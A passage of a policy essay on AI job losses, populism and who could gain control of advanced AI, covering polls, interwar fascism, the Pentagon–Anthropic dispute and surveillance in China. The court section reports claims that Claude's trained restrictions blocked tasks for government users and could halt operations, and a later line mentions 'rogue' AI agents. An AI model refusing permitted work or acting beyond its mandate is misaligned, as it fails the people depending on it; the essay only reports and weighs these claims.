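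If Reich is right, AI could give left and right a shared target. The two speakers agree on whom to attack, but that does not show that they agree on who should hold power afterwards. A voter who wants to take AI away from billionaires could support a tax, a public fund, an independent regulator or a president who seizes the companies. In a poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That is a demand for democratic control, but an authoritarian leader could easily claim to speak for the public.

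Trump has not consistently taken up the cause. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he was considering a government review of AI models before their release, a reversal of his earlier approach. Sacchi and Buzzelli recount that by September he was rejecting new safeguards on the grounds that they would help China. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

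The November 2026 midterm elections gave voters their first large-scale chance to react to AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that many people blamed on data centers. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. Voters had ranked AI last among 13 issues in the poll that Gold reported, and they ranked it last again in Cygnal's survey after the election.

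The election still mattered for AI. Transformer noted that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favoring safety rules did well. It judged that Congress had become much more likely to pass strong legislation, though Trump would have to sign it. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. So far, American discontent with AI has strengthened a legislature that is likely to investigate both the companies and the president, which is a check on their power, although Democrats might have won just as easily without the issue because voters often punish the president's party in midterm elections.

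### What would it take for an authoritarian party to adopt the issue?

An authoritarian party could gain support from AI job losses without promising to restrict AI, as radical-right parties did when robots replaced workers. It could praise AI as a source of national strength and still win over unemployed office workers by promising to cut immigration. The speeches in the 33 parliaments suggest that this would be easier for the radical right than promising to restrict AI, since it would not have to change its position on technology.

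Such a party could campaign against AI itself only if enough voters cared about the subject. McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 American presidential election, because its effects will by then be personal to many voters. Chueri and Törnberg also think that visible job losses could give the radical right an opening. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that radical-right voters are as sensitive as anyone to AI's effects on jobs, so the demand already exists among these parties' own supporters. The issue still lacks urgency, but that could change quickly if large employers began to dismiss experienced staff and said that AI was the reason.

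The party would also have to explain why it no longer wanted the country to race ahead on AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli see a growing rift between big technology companies and the populist right, which would make breaking with those companies less damaging. A party could keep its nationalism by attacking foreign AI companies, or by accusing domestic ones of betraying the nation's workers. An opposition party could do this more easily, since a governing party is blamed if growth slows and usually wants AI for its own administration and army.

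Even a radical-right party that made AI its main issue would not necessarily seek, or win, unchecked power over the technology. It could promise a robot tax or limits on dismissals and pass them through parliament. To justify unchecked power, its leader would have to convince voters that ordinary laws had failed, for example because companies had ignored them, courts had struck them down or the legislature had never passed any. The polls suggest that few Americans believe this now, since the public prefers regulators and scientists to the president. But the polls also suggest that the argument would appeal to some voters, because most already doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. A leader could ask for control of AI by promising to "keep AI under human control", which is the public's most popular demand.

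## When has economic distress actually brought authoritarians to power?

Economic distress has often won votes for the far right, but it has seldom ended a democracy by itself. Research on imports and robots provides little evidence on whether those votes lead to the end of democracy, because it compares regions within countries that stayed democratic. Crises that hurt whole countries at once, above all the Great Depression, provide better evidence.

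### The far right between the world wars

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines 171 elections in 28 countries, most of them European, to find out whether Germany's experience was typical. It counts votes for parties that wanted to replace the system of government, not just the people in office. These were communist parties on the left and, on the right, fascist and similar parties, which the paper calls fascist for short.

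The average combined vote for these parties rose from less than 4% before 1929 to almost 11% afterwards. The second figure uses the best result after 1929, so it overstates the typical rise.

A single year of poor growth had no reliable effect on the fascist vote, but the worse growth was over three years or more, the better fascists did. De Bromhead and colleagues suggest that societies can usually withstand a sudden shock, but that some people turn to extreme solutions once they expect the bad times to continue.

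The fascist vote also rose much more in some kinds of country than in others:

| Type of country | Average rise in the fascist vote after 1929 |
|---|---|
| Democratic before 1914 | Less than 1.5 points |
| Neutral or on the winning side in the First World War | 2.5 points |
| On the losing side, leaving out Germany | More than 8 points |
| No fascists in parliament before the Depression | 1.3 points |
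| Fascists already in parliament | 7.5 points |

These groups overlap, since most of the countries that lost the war were also new democracies. Fascists who already had seats in parliament when the crisis began could use them to rally support, but they may also have held those seats because voters there had always been more receptive to fascism.

Long experience of democracy gave the most dependable protection. A slump raised the fascist vote strongly in countries that were not democratic before 1914, but the estimated effect was only about a seventh as large in older democracies. Of the national traits that the researchers tested in this way, only democratic experience still changed the effect of a slump when they left Germany out.

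Even in Germany, the slump explains only between an eighth and two-fifths of the rise in the far-right vote. The economy grew by about 18% in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16% in the three years to 1932. Depending on the model, a reversal of that size would be expected to raise the far-right vote by 4.7 or 7.8 points. The actual rise was 19 points if two older nationalist and conservative parties count as far right throughout, and 40 points if they do not.

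Communists gained much less, and their vote had no clear link to economic growth. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this to the left's choices. From 1928, communist parties treated social democrats as their main enemy, and many social democrats were waiting for capitalism to collapse instead of proposing ways to fix it. Fascists promised to act, but in Sweden the social democrats did too, and there it was the social democrats who gained.

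The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, whom de Bromhead and colleagues cite as a dissenter, argued that economic failure does not consistently predict either the decline of democracy or growing support for its enemies. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because de Bromhead and colleagues studied votes, and a fascist party can win 10% of the vote without governing.

### Which Germans turned to the Nazis?

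Germany's economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932, and unemployment rose from 1.4 million people in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. But the unemployed were less likely than other Germans to vote for Hitler.

Germans voted in secret, so *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) has to infer each group's vote from the occupations and election results in each area. Suppose an area has 1,000 voters, of whom 500 are self-employed, and 700 people vote Nazi. At least 200 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi, because only 300 people voted for anyone else. A statistical model then estimates where the true number lies between 200 and 500.

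King and colleagues found that people hurt by the Depression voted differently depending on their risk of unemployment. The unemployed, and workers in danger of losing their jobs, leaned toward the Communists or, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats. Shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic workers and people who helped in family businesses had become poorer but were unlikely to become unemployed. In Protestant areas, this group, which the researchers call the working poor, shifted to the Nazis far more than the country as a whole did. Other blue-collar and white-collar workers there shifted about as much as the national average.

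Each group had practical reasons for its choice. The Communists offered policies for people without work, but they also wanted common ownership, which could have meant shopkeepers losing their shops. The Nazis defended private property while denouncing big business and the government. In Catholic areas, the Church discouraged people from voting Nazi, and many domestic workers stayed loyal to the Center Party, which was close to the Church and linked to local welfare programs.

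Some of the detailed estimates are doubtful. The model implies that more than 90% of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe. It also shows self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment strongly supporting the Social Democrats and the Center Party, which King and colleagues could not explain. The finding that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists is more reliable, because earlier research found the same thing.

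Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, added to the distress by raising taxes and cutting spending to balance the budget. Between 1930 and 1932, inflation-adjusted spending fell by 14% at the national level and 8% in the states.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about 100 cities and 1,000 districts across the four German elections from 1930 to 1933. In cities where public spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi vote share was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Local politicians had little control over the spending cuts, so the Nazi vote is less likely to have caused them. The pattern also held between neighboring districts on opposite sides of a state border, where economic conditions were similar but state budgets differed.

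Deaths may be part of the explanation, since death rates were higher where cities cut health spending more, and the Nazis gained more votes there. Tax increases had the largest effect in districts with many self-employed people and few blue-collar workers, which fits the findings of King and colleagues. As with British welfare cuts after 2010, voters seem to have reacted to what the government did as well as to the economy.

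### How Hitler came to office

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and their vote was falling when Hitler became chancellor (Galofré-Vilà et al.).

| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Less than 3% | End of an economic boom |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | First austerity decree |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | After two years of cuts |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | Cuts easing, economy improving |
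| March 1933 | 44% | Hitler already chancellor, with widespread violence and intimidation |

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and other conservatives had pressed for the appointment because they thought they could control him. Even after the March election, the Nazis needed the 8% of the vote won by their nationalist allies for a bare majority.

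Hindenburg had this choice partly because parliament had already lost much of its power. Brüning had imposed his budgets by emergency decree, and parliament had accepted them without formal debate. Von Papen had then governed with almost no support in parliament. Hard times helped the Nazis win a third of the vote, but a few politicians put them in power. The economy grew by 6% between 1932 and 1933, so the Nazi vote might have kept falling if Hindenburg had waited another year.

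### Financial crises and the far right

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) tested whether the far right also gains after crises in other periods. They used results from 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, though their data on far-right votes begin in 1919. They looked at what followed banking crises that brought bank runs, large losses or government rescues.

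In the five years after such a crisis, the far-right vote rose by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% of the vote would reach about 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Governing majorities also shrank, parliaments became more fragmented, and street protests increased.

Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on politics. Even very deep recessions, in which output fell by nearly 6% a year on average, had much weaker effects if there was no banking crisis. Funke and colleagues note that the far right often blames minorities or foreigners, and that this seems to attract voters after a financial crash. A crash may also make people angrier than a recession because bankers and the politicians who rescue them are easy to blame.

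Many of the parties that gained had no plan to abolish democracy. Funke and colleagues count right-wing populists as far right, and since the Second World War these populist parties have gained more from crises than neo-Nazi and traditional fascist ones. Norway and Finland both remained democracies after such parties grew. Norway's Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989, after a banking crisis, and Finland's True Finns rose from 4.1% in 2007 to 19.1% in 2011.

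### What populists do once in office

The same three economists, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, also studied populists who came to power. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), they classified almost 1,500 presidents and prime ministers of 60 countries since 1900. They counted leaders as populist only in clear cases, where scholars' case studies described them as claiming to be the people's only true representative. They found 51 populists, about half of them on the left.

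Populists stayed in office for eight years on average, compared with four for other leaders. Few left in a regular way, such as by losing an election. Many resigned or faced impeachment over scandals, refused to step down, or fell in coups. Under populists, courts and the press typically became less free, and other checks on the government weakened. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in a similar mix of countries without a populist leader, so populists can prolong the economic distress that helped them win.

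Only a few of the 51 populists became dictators, so populists in office threaten the checks on power much more often than they abolish elections. The difference in time in office may also be partly due to the countries themselves, because weak courts make it easier for any leader to stay in power.

Many of these leaders took office after a recession or economic crisis, but that does not mean crises usually produce populist leaders. Suppose 25 of the 51 came to power after a crisis, and the 60 countries had 500 crises over the period. Then only 5% of the crises would have been followed by a populist taking office.

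### Why hard times usually just change the government

In a slump, voters mostly turn against whoever is in office. King and colleagues argue that Germans did the same and only the consequences were extraordinary. The outcome depends on the alternatives voters have. American unemployment was also very high in the early 1930s, but voters replaced a Republican president, Herbert Hoover, with a Democrat, Franklin Roosevelt. After the financial crisis of 2008, voters in many democracies removed their governments, and few of those countries came close to dictatorship.

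In a country with two main parties, an angry voter usually has one realistic alternative, so a new extremist party struggles to break through. But radicals can take over one of the main parties from within. In a system with many parties, a new one can enter parliament more easily, but it normally needs partners to govern, and they can refuse.

Germany is only one case, and the interwar research explains how people voted better than why democracies ended. Still, some conditions recur in the cases where economic distress did the most political damage. The table compares these conditions with a future in which AI eliminates many jobs.

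| Condition | Historical evidence | Would it apply to AI job losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Distress lasts for years | Three years of poor growth raised the fascist vote, while one year made no reliable difference | Yes, if displaced workers cannot find comparable jobs |
| Democracy is new | A slump had about seven times the effect in newer democracies | Mostly not in the United States and Western Europe |
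| A radical party is already established | Fascists gained 7.5 points where they already had seats and 1.3 where they had none | Yes, in much of Europe |
| The government makes things worse | Nazis gained more where German austerity was harsher | Unclear, but few parties now propose compensation |
| People in power let the radicals in | Hindenburg appointed Hitler without a Nazi majority | Depends on who holds office |

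### How AI job losses would differ from past crises

German unemployment quadrupled in four years, while AI has so far mainly slowed the hiring of young people in some occupations. A slower shock gives governments more time to respond, but it can also last longer. Most jobs lost in a recession return in some form when the economy recovers, whereas an occupation that AI has replaced may never recover. Since the fascist vote followed several years of decline, a slow and lasting loss of work could do more political damage than a short, severe one.

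The Depression cut the incomes of factory workers, farmers and shopkeepers at the same time. AI would probably affect certain occupations first, so fewer people would suffer at once. The closest parallel to Germany's working poor may be freelancers and owners of small firms. An illustrator whose clients switch to AI may lose half their income without becoming unemployed, and may get nothing from unemployment insurance. If the German pattern held, these people could be more open to the radical right than people who had lost their jobs outright. But Germany's working poor and unemployed also differed in religion and in what the parties offered them, so the analogy may not hold.

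**Growth.** National income fell in the Depression and in most of the banking crises, but AI could destroy jobs while making a country richer. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year while a fifth of workers lose a quarter of their pay. The interwar estimates use national growth, so they would predict a weaker far right even though millions of people would be worse off. They are a poor guide to this case because output and employment fell together in the 1930s.

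Growth would also give a government more money to pay displaced workers. Brüning's Germany could not borrow abroad after 1930, but a country with an AI boom could tax the gains. It would have to change its taxes to do so, since many governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which might be shrinking.

If the government did not share the gains from AI, inequality would rise. Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, found that inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where elected leaders weaken democracy from within. Even rich and long-established democracies are at risk if they are very unequal. This is a correlation across countries, and leaders who weaken democracy may also make their countries more unequal. Still, it is a reason not to rely too much on the interwar finding that old democracies were nearly immune, because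 that finding concerns votes for parties that openly rejected democracy. A modern leader can win as a mainstream candidate and weaken the courts later.

AI could also cause a financial crisis if investors lost confidence in AI companies and the losses brought down banks. A country could then face a crash while AI was replacing workers. The evidence on banking crises would apply directly, and the far right could gain even if AI had eliminated few jobs.

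## Who would gain control of advanced AI in a backlash?

Leaders already in office are best placed to gain control of AI in a backlash, because they already hold much of the legal power they would need. A radical party would first have to win an election. AI companies would probably lose some freedom, though less than angry voters might want. Legislatures could gain lasting power by passing laws, but they act slowly. Authoritarian governments abroad would gain mostly if democracies slowed their AI development.

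| Who | What a backlash could give them | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A sitting president or prime minister | Public support for using existing powers against AI companies, and perhaps shares in them | Courts, the legislature, the next election |
| AI companies | Little directly, though strict rules might keep out smaller rivals | Taxes and licensing, dependence on large national markets |
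| Legislatures and independent regulators | Votes for new laws and money to enforce them | Vetoes, slow procedures, dismissal of regulators |
| Authoritarian governments abroad | A smaller gap with democratic rivals | Their own technical capacity |

Authoritarian control of AI requires unchecked power over what the strongest systems do or who may use them. Taxing or licensing AI companies would not by itself give anyone that power.

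### What a president can already do

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with jobs, shows how much an American president can attempt without a new popular mandate.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove all limits on military use and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and fire without a human decision.

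The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

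The table lists the powers that Trump and Hegseth used, threatened to use or discussed in 2026.

| Power | What it does | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain law of 2018 | Shuts a supplier out of an agency's contracts and subcontracts | An appeals court upheld its use against Anthropic |
| A separate defense procurement law | Also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a risk | A district court struck down its use |
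| Presidential order to all agencies | Ends government use of a company's products | A district court blocked it |
| Order to defense contractors | Stops them from dealing with a company even on civilian work | A district court blocked it |
| Defense Production Act | Could compel a company to supply its product | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Government shares in AI companies | Give the government income and perhaps votes | Trump said he might seek them |

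The powers that the courts blocked reach much further than the one they upheld. Suppose an AI company earns 5% of its revenue from the Pentagon and another 30% from firms that also hold defense contracts. Excluding the company from the Pentagon's supply chain puts at risk the 5% and whatever part of the 30% comes from military work, while banning contractors from all dealings with the company puts the whole 35% at risk.

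### Why two courts disagreed about Anthropic

In August 2026, California judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The two cases concerned different laws, so one designation could stand while the other remained struck down.

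Under the 2018 law, the head of an agency must state in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The agency must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can delay both in an emergency.

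In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Claude met this definition. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also noted that Anthropic and the department had recently disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

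Lin looked at similar facts and saw little risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic could not access the systems the military ran or see how the military used the model, and it could enforce its two limits only through the contract. The incident the government cited most involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version built for national security work. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat.

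The disagreement is partly about deference. The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The disagreement is also about whether a refusal counts as manipulation. If it does, a great many suppliers with safety restrictions could be risks. CCIA objects to the ruling on these grounds in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is an industry association that backed Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral, but its worry follows from the court's reasoning.

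The Pentagon's side has a democratic argument too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that an essential supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If Amodei is right, "all lawful uses" permits things that no legislature has considered. Congress could settle the question by writing the limits into law, so that neither the company nor the Pentagon sets them alone.

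### Did the Pentagon gain control of AI?

The designation shut Claude out rather than giving Hegseth command of it, so the Pentagon had to rely on other suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply have declined to buy the product.

The Pentagon's larger gain in control may be over the rest of the industry. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic says the business it lost cost it billions of dollars, and other companies that saw this may drop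 their own limits without being asked.

Courts still checked some of this, ruling against the government on the broadest orders. The appeals case was still open as of November 2026. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official said in September that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk despite Lin's ruling. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force at the time, so the statement did not defy the ruling. The case shows an executive with wide powers that courts can still limit, which falls short of authoritarian control.

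A backlash over jobs would make these powers politically easier to use. A president who punishes a company that voters like may lose votes at the next election. If voters blame AI companies for their lost jobs, the punishment could be popular whatever its real purpose, because people may not distinguish between penalizing a company for layoffs and forcing it to drop its limits on surveillance. Many Americans already want the government, not the companies, to have the final say in safety disputes.

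### Government shares in AI companies

Voters might welcome some new government powers, such as ownership of AI companies, as compensation for lost jobs. In June 2026, Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Trump argued that the stakes would make Americans richer, as Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

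OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by early July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). In October, Trump told TIME that he might seek stakes in both companies, and threatened penalties over AI agents that go rogue (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

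A 5% stake would do little to compensate people. In a company worth $1 trillion, it would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, and people would receive that only if the government sold the shares. It would also carry too few votes to decide anything at a shareholders' meeting. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half, which would be worth ten times as much and carry far more votes.

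Even a small stake could change how the government behaves. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of regulatory conflicts of interest. An official who refuses to license a model lowers the value of the government's shares, and a company that has given the government shares may expect gentler treatment than one that has not. As with Sanders's proposed fund, much depends on whether the president could dismiss the people who manage the stake.

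A president may not need a new law to get such a stake. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that Congress had already funded. AI companies receive few grants of that size, but they need government contracts, export permission and approval for power plants, and a president can offer help with these in return for a stake.

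### What protects the AI companies?

AI companies already control the most capable systems, so a backlash would mainly threaten that control. Ownership gives them the legal right to decide who may use a model and on what terms. Their capital lets them buy the computing power and hire the people that new models need, and few governments can quickly do the same. Lin's order illustrates the bargaining power this creates. Months after calling Anthropic a threat to national security, the government was discussing working with the company on a new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

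Companies can also protect themselves by threatening to move abroad. The threat is credible against small countries or a single American state, but weak against the United States or the European Union. A company can move its headquarters, many of its staff and copies of its models, but not its data centers or power supplies. It would also still want to sell to people in the country it left, and that country can regulate whatever companies sell there. If a country with 2% of a company's customers proposed a costly licensing law, the company might leave the market and lose 2% of its revenue. If the country had 40% of its customers, leaving would cost more than almost any license. The American government could also use export controls to stop a company from taking its models with it.

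In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that managers usually get their way on issues voters ignore, because politicians rely on business for expertise and nobody punishes them for it. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians have more to gain from opposing business. Voters have so far ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns, so AI companies still benefit from this inattention on most questions. Mass layoffs would probably draw voters' attention to AI and end that advantage.

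Public anger could lead AI companies to ally with the president rather than shift power from companies to legislatures. A company that fears strict laws could, for example, offer the president shares, jobs in certain states or unrestricted military use of its models in exchange for protection. The president could then tell voters that the company had been made to give something up, while the company escaped rules that Congress might have written. Altman's offer may be a sincere attempt to share wealth, a bid for goodwill or both, and public evidence does not show which. Such an alliance would be more dangerous than either side acting alone, because the company has the AI systems and the president has the police, the army and influence over regulators.

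### Could legislatures and regulators gain more?

Most people polled want independent regulators, and a backlash could supply the votes to create them, but there are obstacles, as Britain and the United States show.

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, said that Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The plan would spread power over AI if countries turned it into national laws with real inspectors. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so any text they all accept is likely to leave enforcement to each government. Neither a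 requirement for human oversight nor the public's demand for human control specifies which people would be in charge.

A British law would be a stronger check, but it may come later. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, so the initiative centralises decisions around the prime minister in the short run.

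In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If Democrats held 240 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, they would need 7 Republican senators to pass a bill. To override a veto, they would need 14 Republican senators and 50 Republican representatives.

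Congress has ways around a veto. Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. Congress could also add limits on military AI to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to block. Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of that bill. It could use the same bill to narrow the 2018 law, for example by stating that a supplier's openly declared restrictions are not sabotage.

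That law also shows the danger of legislating in alarm. Officials had typically reserved such designations for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries, and Reuters called the move against Anthropic unprecedented. If mass layoffs led Congress to rush through an emergency AI law, the law might give the president broad discretion to allow fast action, and a later president could use that discretion for something else.

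A regulator can also lose its independence after the law has passed. In 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, although a statute barred their removal without cause. An AI regulator's independence would depend on the courts, and on whether its members' terms were staggered so that no single president could appoint them all.

### What would authoritarian governments gain?

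An authoritarian government doesn't need a backlash to use AI against its own people, and protests may lead it to buy more AI. The best evidence is from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of social unrest with records of government purchases. The data covered 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

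They found that the two reinforced each other:

1. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI.
2. Areas that had bought more of it then had less unrest.
3. The companies that won the contracts developed more new products afterwards, for commercial customers as well as for the government.

It is hard to test whether AI reduced protest, because governments buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors and which officials can't control. Weather that favors protest led to less protest where the authorities had bought more AI than where they had bought less.

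The commercial gains matter most for how long the regime's control can last. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI entrenches the regime, while the regime's spending on political control stimulates further innovation. Many people had expected repression to hold back a country's technology. A dictatorship that has to choose between control and innovation will eventually fall behind, but China seems to have avoided that choice with facial recognition.

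The study suggests that if AI eliminated many jobs in China, laid-off workers might protest, their local governments would probably buy more surveillance, and later protests would be smaller. A backlash against the government could therefore strengthen it. The study can't show how a democracy would become authoritarian, since China already was. It also concerns facial recognition cameras, a much narrower technology than the systems that now write code and prove theorems.

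China's government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne, reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the commerce ministry said that most AI would remain freely exportable. The United States restricts exports too, but Chinese companies have no independent court in which to contest how the ministry uses the controls, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

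A backlash in a democracy could help China's government by slowing a rival. If American companies were nine months ahead and a public outcry stopped their work for six, their lead could fall to three. Trump has rejected new safeguards on these grounds, but most of what voters ask for wouldn't have this effect. An independent review before release might delay a product by weeks without stopping research, and compensating displaced workers wouldn't slow research at all. The objection applies best to a long halt on building data centers. Fear of China also strengthens the president, who can cite it to justify overriding both companies and Congress.

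### Could rulers gain power simply because they need workers less?

A rival argument is that job losses could shift control even if nobody votes for a strongman. Ordinary people have power partly because governments and employers need them. If AI did their work, they could lose that power while keeping all their legal rights.

Part of the argument comes from a theory of how people got the vote. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why ruling elites ever gave it to the poor. In their model, the elite fears revolt. It can promise to share its wealth, but nobody believes the promise, because the elite can break it once the crowds have gone home. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible. In a simple version, a revolt that succeeds destroys some of the country's income and divides the rest among the poor, so it pays if:

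share of income going to the rich > share of income the revolt would destroy

If the rich receive 60% of total income and a revolt would destroy 40% of the total, the poor would end up with 60% of the original total, up from 40%. If a revolt would destroy 70%, they would be left with 30% and would be better off not revolting.

AI could change both sides of this. As owners replace workers with AI, the rich get a larger share, and revolt becomes more attractive. But AI could also help rulers to prevent one. To see which matters more, add the chance that a revolt fails and leaves the rebels with nothing. Revolt then pays if:

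chance of success × (1 − share destroyed) > workers' present share of income

If workers receive 40% of output and a revolt would destroy 40% of it, they gain from revolting only if the chance of success is above 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If AI cuts their share to 20%, a chance above 33% is enough. So job losses alone would make rulers more afraid of the public. Rulers gain only if surveillance and automated policing reduce the chance of success faster than layoffs lower this threshold. In China, facial recognition reduced later protests, a step in that direction, but ordinary local protests are very different from a revolution.

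Strikes are a more ordinary source of power, and job losses weaken them directly. A strike works when employers would lose more from halted production than from meeting the strikers' demands. If AI can do the strikers' jobs, the employer loses little. Workers whom AI can't yet replace, such as electricians who connect data centers, might gain power for a time, but there are far fewer of them.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

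*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the police and army. This dependence has pushed even autocrats to educate people and keep them fairly content. If AI produced most of a country's income, ran its offices and staffed its security forces, the government would have less reason to care what people want. Elections could continue, but politicians would have less need to act on the results.

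They draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax have less of a claim to be heard. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the text AI models process, makes the same comparison. It adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They illustrate the argument better than poor countries would, because their citizens can live comfortably and still have no say in government.

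Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth promotes authoritarian rule. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that the two tend to go together. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil may do more to keep dictators in place than to destroy established democracies, and the countries where AI companies are richest are mostly democracies already.

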